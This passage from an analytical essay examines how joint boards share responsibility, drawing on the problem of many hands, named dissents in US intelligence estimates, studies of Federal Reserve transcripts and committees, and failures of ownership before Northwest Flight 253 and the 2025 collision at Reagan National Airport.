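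Sharing a decision among more voters doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's share of the blame, because an observer who judges people by their choices can blame all three voters fully for an unfair split. But the recipients in these games knew how each person had voted. When a board's votes are secret, its members can be protected even from readers who would be willing to blame each of them. Publishing the votes would remove that protection without changing how many people shared the decision.

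### Blaming the chief, everyone or each contributor

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He rejected the two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming the group as a whole, and preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Bovens compared similar remedies and added the option of holding the organisation itself to account as a single body.

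Blaming the chief is simple because outsiders know at once whom to summon. But chiefs often learn of problems late, and Bovens notes that ministers in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have tended to accept blame only for matters they knew about and could influence. A chief who accepts responsibility may also cut short the search for others who were responsible. According to Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, political leaders who accept responsibility typically suffer few consequences. Blaming the chairman of a joint board is even less effective, because the chairman doesn't command the other members and each answers to a different superior.

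Blaming the organisation spares investigators from working out who did what. Bovens objects that penalties on an organisation may fall on innocent people or the taxpayer, and that organisations don't always learn from being penalised. A joint board may not even have a budget to pay a fine.

Blaming every member equally is usually unfair. Bovens gives the example of a fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where equal blame would treat a statistician who only processed data the same as the director who ordered secret accounts. He accepts that collective blame can suit small groups of equals, which describes many joint boards fairly well. Collective blame might encourage members to watch one another, but it would also give them less reason to object, because dissenters would share the blame, as they did in Butler's collective verdict on Iraq.

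Judging each member by her contribution is the fairest remedy, but it takes the most work. Bovens considers it the most promising, provided that individuals have a real chance to act responsibly. Thompson suggests describing the failure narrowly. Investigators may not be able to name one person who caused a huge oil spill, but they can often find out who skipped a routine safety precaution. An inquiry into a board could similarly ask who removed a caveat from a draft. Officials couldn't excuse themselves by saying they hadn't foreseen a particular mistake if it was a common kind that any competent person would guard against.

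Even taken together, the faults of individuals may seem too small for the disaster that followed. Thompson therefore wants governments to appoint people to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its weaknesses, so that it is clear who has failed if they neglect the job.

When a board makes a joint judgement, it is easier to restore someone who can be questioned about it than someone who can be blamed for it. A government could require the board's chairman to appear before a parliamentary committee and explain the evidence, the disagreements and the final wording, even if he had made no mistake himself. Separate hearings with each agency are a poor substitute, because each agency head can explain her own contribution and leave the others to explain the combined judgement.

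Investigators can face the same difficulty as the boards they examine. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 had ten members from both main American parties and chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson criticises its report for saying that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. One of the commission's co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission.

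## Whether naming members improves or distorts their judgement

The co-chair feared that a list of names would break up his commission. His fear resembles the last premise in the case against joint boards, that outsiders cannot restore individual accountability without harming the board's judgement. Evidence on this premise comes from American intelligence agencies, which have printed named disagreements in joint estimates for decades, and from the US central bank, which publishes what each member of its interest-rate committee said.

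### How an agency records a dissent

An agency that dislikes a judgement in a draft estimate first tries to change it during coordination. If it fails, it can ask the drafters to print its own view in the text, a box or a footnote. It may object to all or part of the judgement, or accept the judgement and ask only for lower confidence.

The rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should fully consider significant differences between agencies and bring them to readers' attention. The directive doesn't require drafters to name the agency that disagreed, and it lets them decide which differences are significant.

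The rules on wording are stricter. Analysts who express a likelihood must choose from a fixed list of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. They also shouldn't avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. In the earlier example of a possible invasion, three agencies privately put the chance at 70, 40 and 15 per cent. In the directive's terms, these are "likely" (55 to 80 per cent), "unlikely" (20 to 45) and "very unlikely" (5 to 20). The compromise that the country "could invade with little warning" gives no likelihood. A board that followed the directive would have to agree on one term or tell the minister that its members disagreed.

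Confidence is separate from likelihood. An agency can think an event likely but have low confidence in that view because its sources are few or untested. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. According to a National Intelligence University research paper, the 2002 estimate on Iraq was among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how well analysts express uncertainty.

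### What readers do with a dissent

In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request*, an analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, Emily Harding says that dissents are fairly common and that showing them to policymakers can only help. She also says that agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves, which is a reason to read dissents with care. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, tends to dissent when it thinks the intercepts contradict the main view. An alert reader can therefore tell from a named dissent, but not from an anonymous one, which source the disagreement is about.

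Many readers don't read intelligence estimates closely. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary of the Iraq estimate before voting on the war. The 2004 internal review of American estimates, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that estimates had rarely carried great weight in policy debates, although readers often used them to promote their own agendas. A dissent makes such use easier by giving a politician a second official view to choose from.

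Agencies may also file some dissents to protect themselves from later blame. Suppose an agency dissents from 20 estimates and proves right four times. It can remind Congress of those four for years, and few people will look up the other 16. The majority also has a reason to offer a dissenting footnote, because doing so ends an argument that might have exposed a weak source. Only a record of every dissent, right or wrong, would show whether an agency was perceptive or just cautious.

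### The British case for one agreed text

Supporters of the British practice argue that a minister who receives one agreed text can't pick the agency view she likes best, which suits a cabinet that decides collectively. They also argue that members can give up a weak position without leaving a record that they lost, and that a drafter has to settle a dispute about the evidence instead of moving it to a footnote.

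Lord Butler's 2004 review asked the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) to state serious limitations in the intelligence beside its main judgements. It left open how the committee should express minority views and did not recommend American-style footnotes. British analysts have since adopted their own scale linking words to probabilities, so an agreed text doesn't have to be vague.

Ministers also see reports from individual agencies and meet their heads, which weakens the argument about picking agencies. Members can settle only the disputes that reach them, and the specialists' doubts about the 2002 Iraq dossier did not reach members.

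### Russia and the 2016 election

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA assessed Russian interference in the US presidential election. All three judged that President Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgement, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

The difference in confidence was small, but it gave Congress someone to question. In May 2017 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, told a Senate committee that he had made the decision himself because this judgement had fewer sources than the others. He described it as an honest difference of opinion. His testimony was accountability in Bovens's sense, at least the part that involves explaining oneself to a forum. There is little sign that this accountability damaged the estimate, and the Senate's intelligence committee later found the different confidence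 levels justified.

In July 2025 the CIA, then led by a Trump appointee, published a review of its own work on the assessment. It did not dispute the broader finding of interference but argued that the agencies with high confidence had claimed more than the evidence supported. If that is right, the NSA's caution looks wise, though the administration had an obvious interest in the result.

### The origin of COVID-19

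In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of the US intelligence agencies' assessment of how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The agencies agreed that natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory-related incident were both plausible, but disagreed about which was more likely.

| Date | Natural exposure | Laboratory-related incident | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
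| June 2023 | The council and four agencies | FBI, moderate confidence; Department of Energy, low confidence | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025, after the CIA's change | The council and four agencies, as last reported | FBI, Department of Energy and CIA | One agency, as last reported |

The 2021 US intelligence summary on the origins of COVID-19 did not name the agencies behind each view, so the public could see how many agencies held a view but could not ask any of them to defend it. The June 2023 report named the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA. By then the Department of Energy had gone from reaching no conclusion to favoring a laboratory incident, and the CIA made the same change in January 2025, with low confidence.

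An advantage of separate positions is that the Department of Energy and the CIA could each revise their view without persuading the others to reopen an agreed text. The disadvantage is that a table like this one looks like a vote. The agencies drew on much of the same limited evidence, so agreement among four of them doesn't amount to four independent assessments. Some also had far more scientific expertise than others.

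### The memo on a Venezuelan gang

The hardest case for supporters of named judgements came in 2025. On 15 March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century law, to deport Venezuelans whom his administration suspected of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The National Intelligence Council had concluded the opposite in February, in a memorandum that gave the agencies' shared view but was less formal than a National Intelligence Estimate.

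Harding, relying on press reports of leaked emails, writes that on 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's head to "rethink" the assessment. On 3 April he wrote that it needed "some rewriting" so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. Gabbard's office called the New York Times report on the emails false. Harding notes a more innocent explanation: Kent may have wanted the analysts to consider new interviews with detained migrants. She writes that asking for a second look is normal, but pressing for a particular answer is politicisation.

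The second memo, on 7 April, kept the main conclusion. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument* quotes its judgement that the Maduro government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI agreed but recorded a partial dissent. Its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies in several countries, including the United States.

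The agencies disagreed about how far to trust detained migrants. The FBI gave weight to interviews with them, while most agencies thought detainees might invent links to the regime in the hope of lighter punishment. The memo included half a page on how analysts had judged these sources. Readers could see who disagreed and about what, which is what supporters of recorded dissent want.

Officials then used the dissent much as critics would expect. An ODNI official told FactCheck.org that the FBI's information was "the most robust and accurate" because the bureau works on crime inside the country. That is a reasonable argument about expertise, but it also supported the president's policy. The FBI had held a stronger version of its dissenting view before the council's first memo. The Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S* describes a January 2025 FBI memorandum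 asserting that the regime was actively helping the gang expand.

ODNI released the council's memo on 5 May in response to a freedom of information request. Later that month Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025) reports that her office confirmed the dismissals and said she was acting to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The Washington Post, quoted by Common Dreams, said it was unclear whether either had been directly involved in drafting the memo. The timing suggests that they were punished for the memo's conclusion, but does not prove it.

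Because the administration preferred the FBI's view, the pressure fell on the people responsible for the majority text, not on the dissenters. Naming those responsible for an assessment lets outsiders question them, but it also identifies whom to dismiss. A director who disliked the council's answer could remove its leaders without showing that its analysts had reasoned badly. An anonymous joint text might not have protected the leaders, since the council issued the memo and they were identifiable.

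### The council since then

Gabbard also moved the council from its offices at the CIA into ODNI's own building, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*. The CIA then stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, a Reuters investigation reported shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. The council had relied on the CIA for much of its analysis of countries such as Iran and Russia. In The Straits Times' version of the investigation, *‘Little lily pads’*, two people familiar with the matter said the council had since slowed its work, and five current and former officials said none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

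ODNI disputes the slowdown and says output has stayed near its historic level, while the CIA says it "participates fully" in the council's process. In another version of the report, reproduced in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an official says the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments again in recent months. Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, a newsletter on intelligence history, reports that the official who oversaw the council left in June 2026 along with several of its senior staff. One official says Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, thinks better of the council than Gabbard did.

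Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, described the result as "little lily pads", from which everyone can choose the one they want to listen to. This criticism resembles the British argument for an agreed text. It applies more strongly to separate reports than to footnotes, because a footnote appears beside the view it disputes.

Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House, though they did not say on which subjects. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) claims more broadly that analysts are learning from dismissals and lost security clearances to keep quiet. She is a former CIA analyst who says the administration dismissed her from the National Security Council staff, so she has both direct experience and a grievance.

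Congress has sought to protect analytic objectivity through legislation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a section that would require every agency to survey its staff each year about analytic objectivity. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a section that would write the standards in Directive 203 into law. This would prevent a director from withdrawing the standards on her own, but not from dismissing the people who apply them.

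### Why a member might hide a doubt

Members can distort their judgement because they want to look competent, even when nobody threatens them. A board of two analysts might have to judge whether a factory makes weapons, with both answers equally likely at the start. Each analyst has a 50 per cent chance of being well informed, in which case she always reads the evidence correctly. Otherwise she guesses and is right half the time. Neither analyst knows which kind she is, and their readers don't know either.

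| | Their private views agree | Their private views differ |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Chance that a given analyst is well informed | 60% | 33% |
| Chance that the board's answer is right | 90% | 50% |

Two well-informed analysts never disagree, so if two analysts admit that they disagree, readers can infer that at least one was guessing. Readers' estimate of the chance that each analyst is well informed then falls from 50 to 33 per cent. An analyst who privately doubts her colleague's answer can avoid this by keeping quiet and signing. Readers who take the agreement at face value will then raise their estimate for her to 60 per cent, and even readers who suspect that the board always hides its disputes will leave it at 50.

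If the analysts disagreed openly, the minister would know which answers were right 90 per cent of the time and which were no better than a coin toss. When they always agree in public, she gets equally confident answers that are right 75 per cent of the time overall, and can't tell which are more reliable.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) develops this argument more fully. In its model, committee members care about both making a good decision and appearing well informed, and they talk before they vote. The model predicts that they will present a united front to outsiders and be biased towards the unconventional decision. If everybody expects a project to fail, a committee that approves it seems to have found convincing private evidence, which makes all its members look well informed.

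Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, compares secret with published votes. In her model, members who vote in secret lean towards the result the voting rule favours, so they vote against a reform more often if it needs a large majority. Publishing votes makes them more willing to support the reform, partly because a vote against the expected answer suggests that a member is well informed. Some of these votes for reform will be mistakes, and Levy finds that a secret vote under the right rule can produce better decisions than an open one.

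A British committee that needs agreement to change its text might therefore keep an old judgement too long, while an American agency might dissent too often to look perceptive. Both models assume that readers reward competence. An official whose minister rewards loyalty has different incentives, and the gang memo may fit that case better.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

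The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, already made its members' votes public before 1993. That year, most members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their earlier meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts with a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they knew others would read it.

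Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked for members who voiced disagreement with the chairman's proposals during meetings, whether or not they later voted against him. After 1993, members became less willing to disagree aloud. This matters because a spoken objection can still change a colleague's mind, while a formal dissent usually comes after the debate has ended. However, the economy also changed in those years, so members may have had less to disagree about.

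Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) addressed part of that problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by using software to sort the committee's discussions into topics and comparing newer members with more experienced ones. All faced the same economy, but newcomers had more reputation to gain or lose, so publication should have affected them most. With publication, newcomers brought more data and covered more topics when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests better preparation. When the committee discussed policy, however, they conformed more and engaged less with their colleagues.

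The researchers then measured how far a member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, and the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. But a member can influence a conversation without being right, and neither study shows that the committee set interest rates any better or worse.

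### Committees whose members vote in the open

Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested the reputation argument directly in a laboratory experiment, reported in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. Members of small committees received private information of differing quality, discussed it and voted, while an observer tried to judge each member's competence. The observer saw only the committee's decision in one version, also the individual votes in another, and the discussion as well in a third.

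In the laboratory experiment, openness made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting. Members still revealed more than the theory predicted, so some were franker than a purely self-interested person would be. Participants were told to impress an observer and paid for doing so, which made their incentive clearer and perhaps stronger than that of an official with a secure post. However, researchers can measure mistakes in a laboratory, which they couldn't do in the Federal Reserve studies.

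The order in which members speak matters too. Outside experts on advisory committees help the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether to approve drugs. They used to vote one after another, so later voters heard earlier votes. In 2007 the agency began moving to simultaneous votes, after which each member states their vote and reasons for the record. Newham and Midjord compared the two procedures in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* and found evidence that some members had followed earlier votes when voting was sequential.

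The new procedure names members as fully as the old one. Each member must now commit to her vote before hearing her colleagues' votes, so she can't copy them, though the discussion beforehand can still sway her. Some of the harm people attribute to openness may come from letting members see one another's answers too early, which is also how a lead drafter's first figure anchors a board.

### Answering for the method or for the outcome

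People can hold a board member to account for how she reached a judgement or for whether it proved right. Directive 203 mainly covers how analysts reach their judgements. Every agency must evaluate samples of its work against the directive's standards, which cover matters such as how analysts describe sources and consider alternatives. Analysts who suspect political bias can complain in confidence to an official called an ombuds.

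Checking an analyst's method rather than results is fairer to someone who reasons well but is unlucky. It also allows a reviewer to act before the outcome is known, which in intelligence may never happen. But the reviewer needs a reliable test of good method. ODNI uses a rating scale, and *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions both its reliability (whether different reviewers would give the same paper similar marks) and its validity (whether the marks reflect good analysis). An analyst who knows the scale can also learn to write papers that score well without thinking any harder.

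Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. This also depends on the audience having a legitimate reason to ask, wanting accuracy, and caring more about the reasoning than about a particular result. People tend to drift towards the audience's view when they know it, and if they have already committed to a position, they look for reasons to defend it.

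The officials who wrote the second memo on Tren de Aragua faced nearly the opposite conditions. They had already stated a judgement, and they knew what answer the administration preferred. They deserve credit for keeping their conclusion, but a board can't rely on its members to resist such pressure every time.

*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang et al., 2017) gives more support to judging people by results. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their outcomes, their reasoning, both or neither. Forecasters who had to answer for something were more accurate than those who did not. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those who answered for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters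 who answered for both kept part of each advantage.

Tetlock worked on both papers, and their findings conflict less than they first appear to. Forecasters in the tournament could learn from many clear results, but a joint board may issue only a few major estimates a year, some of which nobody can score. Suppose one member is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. Over ten questions, the weaker member does at least as well as the stronger one about 40 per cent of the time. Over a hundred questions, that falls to about 8 per cent. A government that promotes or dismisses people after a single famous estimate is therefore mostly rewarding or punishing luck.

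The motive for a united front is also weaker when readers can learn the outcome. In the example of the two analysts, suppose readers eventually learn what the factory made. If an analyst was right, they can put the chance that she was well informed at 67 per cent, whether or not her colleague agreed with her. An analyst who was wrong must have been guessing. Agreement no longer improves either analyst's reputation, so neither has a reason to hide a disagreement.

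### Recording private figures and scoring them later

To apply these findings, a board could ask every agency for a private probability, with brief reasons, before anyone circulates a draft. The secretariat would seal the figures, and the board would then discuss the question and issue its text as usual. If a parliamentary committee later investigated a failure, it could compare each agency's first figure with the agreed wording and ask, for example, why an agency that had started at 70 per cent signed a reassuring text.

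The Brier score, which the forecasting tournaments used, gives members a reason to state these figures honestly, because members get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the agency that believes an invasion has a 40 per cent chance reports 40, its expected score is 0.48, where lower is better. Reporting 70 to match the defence staff would raise this to 0.66, and reporting 15 to match the foreign ministry would raise it to 0.61.

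This only works if agencies care about their average score. If the government gives a prize or a bigger budget only to the top agency, a mid-ranked member may do better by making an extreme forecast and hoping it turns out right. Agencies would also try to avoid difficult questions, so the board would have to require every member to answer, or at least record who abstained. And a score doesn't measure whether a member brought useful facts to the meeting, so reviewers would need the written reasons to judge that.

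Delaying the release of transcripts does only a little to keep members frank. Federal Reserve officials became more guarded even though their transcripts were held back for five years, presumably because many expected to still have careers to protect when they came out. A 20-year delay would probably make members franker, but most would have retired by then, and nobody could impose a consequence that mattered. A board might do better to keep its discussions private and let a few outsiders see members' positions and reasons soon after each meeting.

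Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require the forum to be the public. A committee of legislators with security clearances could question a named agency head in a closed session, without giving the press names to blame. Fehrler and Hughes's results suggest that even a small audience could make members cautious if its job were to rate their competence. The committee would therefore need to ask mainly about evidence and reasoning, and judge outcomes only over many estimates.

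If the director who can dismiss the council's leaders can also open the sealed figures during a dispute, an agency has good reason to submit the number she wants to see. An auditor or inspector general who answers to the legislature would be a safer custodian, with a rule against opening them until the event has happened or the forecast has expired.

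## Shared warnings that no one has the duty to act on

Sealed forecasts can improve a board's judgment and show what each member thought, but they don't oblige anyone to act. A board may describe a danger correctly while each member assumes another will deal with it. The students who heard a stranger's seizure over an intercom had no assigned duty to help. Because governments can assign duties in advance, whether the warning concerns a terrorist, a flight path or an AI incident, it is fair to ask who was responsible when nobody acts.

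### What a named owner needs

A named owner is the one person or body with the stated duty to act on a finding. Suppose five agencies read a report that the lock on a chemical store is broken, and agree that "agencies should ensure the store is secure". All five can sign that sentence without any of them sending a locksmith. To own the problem, one agency needs four things:

- a stated duty to get the lock mended, or to explain in writing why it can stay broken;
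- authority to order the repair, or to demand it from whoever can;
- a deadline, because otherwise the agency can always say it is about to act;
- someone outside the agency who checks whether the repair happened.

The owner needn't have made the original judgement or do the work itself. It may decide to do nothing, as long as it must record and defend that decision.

### Northwest Flight 253

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb on a Northwest Airlines flight descending into Detroit. The device caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, based in Yemen, had organised the plot.

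Five weeks before Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to bomb Northwest Airlines Flight 253 in December 2009, his father told US embassy officers in Abuja that extremists might have influenced his son, who was planning to go to Yemen. Several agencies had other pieces of information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, five of them at the CIA.

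| Organisation | What it had | What the committee criticised |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The father's warning and the power to revoke his son's visa | Did not revoke the visa |
| CIA | Reports related to Abdulmutallab and access to the other relevant intelligence | Searched too narrowly, and sent out key reporting only after the attack |
| National Security Agency | Information that partly identified him | Did not propose him for the terrorist database or pursue chances to collect more |
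| FBI | Relevant reports in its computer systems | A wrongly configured computer profile kept an analyst from reading them |
| National Counterterrorism Center | Access to the relevant intelligence and a basic record of him | Did not connect the reports or look for more |

Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the government's "primary organization" for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism. The CIA kept a duty to analyse the same material. In its review, the White House (2010) called this overlap "intentional redundancy" that should have added a layer of protection. Analysts at both agencies could have connected the reports, but neither group did.

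The father's warning passed through several offices, and each did a limited job. Embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided that the evidence justified only an entry in a general database of suspected terrorists, which would not keep him off a plane. The NCTC's watchlisting office normally processed the information it received without searching for more. In effect, the embassy relied on specialists to investigate the man, but they only assessed what it had sent.

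The Senate committee concluded that the State Department could have revoked Abdulmutallab's visa on its own authority, but that it relied on the intelligence agencies to judge whether someone belonged on a watchlist. Officials had also misspelled his name, so at first the department believed he had no valid visa. The White House thought officials would have revoked the visa only if analysts had first connected the intelligence and put him on a watchlist. If the committee was right, the department already knew enough to revoke the visa and failed to do so.

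The two reviews largely agreed about responsibility. According to the committee, no agency thought it was its job to spot and follow every terrorist threat. The White House found that no part of the system had taken charge of this threat and followed it through, and that no working process held departments accountable for pursuing leads. It admitted that its own national security staff had failed to notice the gap.

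The NCTC told the committee in its defense that no body had sole responsibility for connecting the evidence, or for failing to. The law gave this defense some support, since "primary" responsibility doesn't mean "sole" responsibility and the CIA had its own duty. But two Republican senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, objected that a team effort is no substitute for making one agency ultimately responsible. They noted that the NCTC's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and that no single office there examined the rest. A lead could therefore be left with no office likely to follow it up because someone had given it a low priority.

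Even an official responsible for following up leads might have missed the plot, because the relevant reports lay among thousands of others and analysts were concentrating on attacks within Yemen. No one could be assigned a lead before it was recognised. But the father's warning concerned a particular man, and following it up required ordinary steps, such as trying other spellings of his name or searching by passport number. An official with a duty to resolve the warning within a week would have had a reason to take those steps.

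The failure had causes besides the lack of clear ownership. The Senate committee thought that the FBI analyst's computer problem and the CIA's late reporting had both mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the White House's view that the analysts who needed the reports could get them, and that information sharing therefore did not appear to have contributed to the failure.

John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, said in a briefing transcribed by American Rhetoric that he had let the president down, and he promised that "we will do better as a team". The White House's *Presidential Memorandum Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack* set out corrective actions and went to the heads of ten departments and agencies. In May 2010 the Daily Herald reported that the NCTC had a new team of analysts to pursue threats "thoroughly and exhaustively" and identify what other agencies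 should do about them.

This gave the team a clear duty, though it could only identify work for the FBI, not require it. No public evaluation of the team appears to exist. The number of attacks would be a poor measure of its performance, because attacks are rare and many foiled plots stay secret. An auditor could learn more by sampling old leads and checking how many had an owner, how many the owner resolved on time, and how many were dropped without being resolved.

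### How an aviation safety team assigns work

American aviation has a joint body that puts more emphasis on action. Regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. According to the team's slides, its members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA, Boeing, and the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. The members analyse accident and incident data, agree which risks matter most, and develop measures to reduce them. The plans for individual measures name a lead organisation and set a timetable.

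The team decides by consensus and its members' commitments are voluntary, so it can't force work on anyone. But an airline or agency that has accepted a task can't easily claim later that it thought someone else was doing it. A risk may still remain unassigned if the only organisation able to fix it declines the task.

The team's original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation by 80 per cent by 2007. It then reported an 83 per cent fall in the fatality rate, which counts deaths rather than accidents. Flying did become much safer, but the figure doesn't isolate the team's contribution, since aircraft, equipment and regulation were improving too. A few large crashes can also make the starting years look unusually bad. The next goal was to halve "fatality risk" between 2010 and 2025. Analysts have to estimate this risk rather than count deaths, for example by judging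 which past crashes a new measure would have prevented, and the people who designed the measure may judge generously.

*Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a government progress report, gives between 0.1 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million people on board in each fiscal year from 2016 to 2020, well below the annual targets of 5.7 to 6.7. But a single crash can raise the rate sharply. If about a billion people fly in a year, the loss of an airliner with 64 people on board adds 6.4 to the rate.

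The FAA's target for the year to September 2025 was a national death rate below 4.4. The government's *Aviation Safety* page listed the FAA's administrator and five other officials with that goal. But being accountable for a national death rate is different from having to decide whether a particular helicopter route runs too close to a runway.

### The close approaches near Reagan Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 as the airliner was about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was using Route 4, which follows the Potomac River past the airport. Even a helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching runway 33.

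The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents, found many earlier warnings. KBIA (2025), a public radio station in Missouri, reported the agency's early count of 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 commercial take-offs and landings. A year later, the NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the final report's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which puts the average at 390 a month, almost exactly the same total over those 39 months.

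Most of these events were not near misses. The count included every time a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which controllers could allow when a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to avoid it. In 85 cases, still about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The full count shows how heavily the airport depended on pilots spotting each other.

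The FAA's air traffic arm had most of the information, including radar data, automated risk alerts and many reports from pilots and controllers. PSA Airlines, which operated flight 5342, could see its own pilots' reports but not the radar-based measures of distance. The Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data and took no part in the industry's data-sharing scheme. AVweb's *FAA Aims To Cut Commercial Accidents By Half* had reported the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's plan to bring in helicopter operators and the military, and the team's slides list the Defense Department as a member. That membership evidently didn't guarantee that an Army battalion near the airport would share its data.

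Better sharing of warnings could have helped even if no one new had been given the duty to act on them. When a helicopter sets off an airliner's collision alarm, the helicopter's pilot may never find out. One operator that did find out used its existing authority to change its procedures.

An FAA order made certain regional directors responsible for reviewing helicopter charts every year, so someone had a stated duty to review the route. The FAA also had the authority to act, as it showed by removing the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts about six weeks after the crash. But it could produce no record of the annual reviews for the Washington area. The directors' duty lacked an effective check. Although the FAA had created an office in 2004 to oversee its air traffic arm, the reviews apparently lapsed without anyone making the directors explain why.

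People with less authority tried to act. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the tower formed a working group on helicopters and proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. Its members recalled that senior managers did not explain why the route stayed. They also asked to mark collision "hotspots" on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident included the FAA's failure to review its routes and data and to act on recommendations.

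The FAA's handling of drug and alcohol tests that night is a smaller example of a group decision causing a missed deadline. Federal rules call for an alcohol test within two hours of a fatal accident where possible, and a drug test within four. The FAA left the decision to managers on a conference call, which could start as late as three hours after they heard of the accident. They decided after almost three and a half hours, when the controllers had already left, and nobody ever tested them for alcohol. Homendy reported no evidence that any controller was impaired. The NTSB now wants a supervisor on the spot to decide. Department of Transportation guidance for airlines already requires this, though it lets the supervisor consult others.

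An outside checker also needs some power. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations after the crash, but it can't order anyone to follow them. In the July *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) credited Congress with historic steps but said the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious gaps.

### Whether sharing was to blame

To show that sharing caused either failure, an investigator would need evidence that someone held back because others had the same information. The State Department's conduct comes closest to such evidence, because it deferred to the intelligence agencies on a decision it could have made alone. The route near Reagan Airport is a poor example for critics of joint boards, because the FAA had the authority, most of the data and a written duty, and still didn't act. The Army operated the helicopter and the FAA ran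 the airspace, but the FAA could have moved the route without the Army's agreement.

In both cases, sharing warnings mostly failed to fix an existing problem. If a joint board had published a perfect estimate of the collision risk, the FAA would have had another document to review. The estimate would have made a difference only if someone had been required to accept or reject it by a set date.

### Overlapping duties as a safeguard

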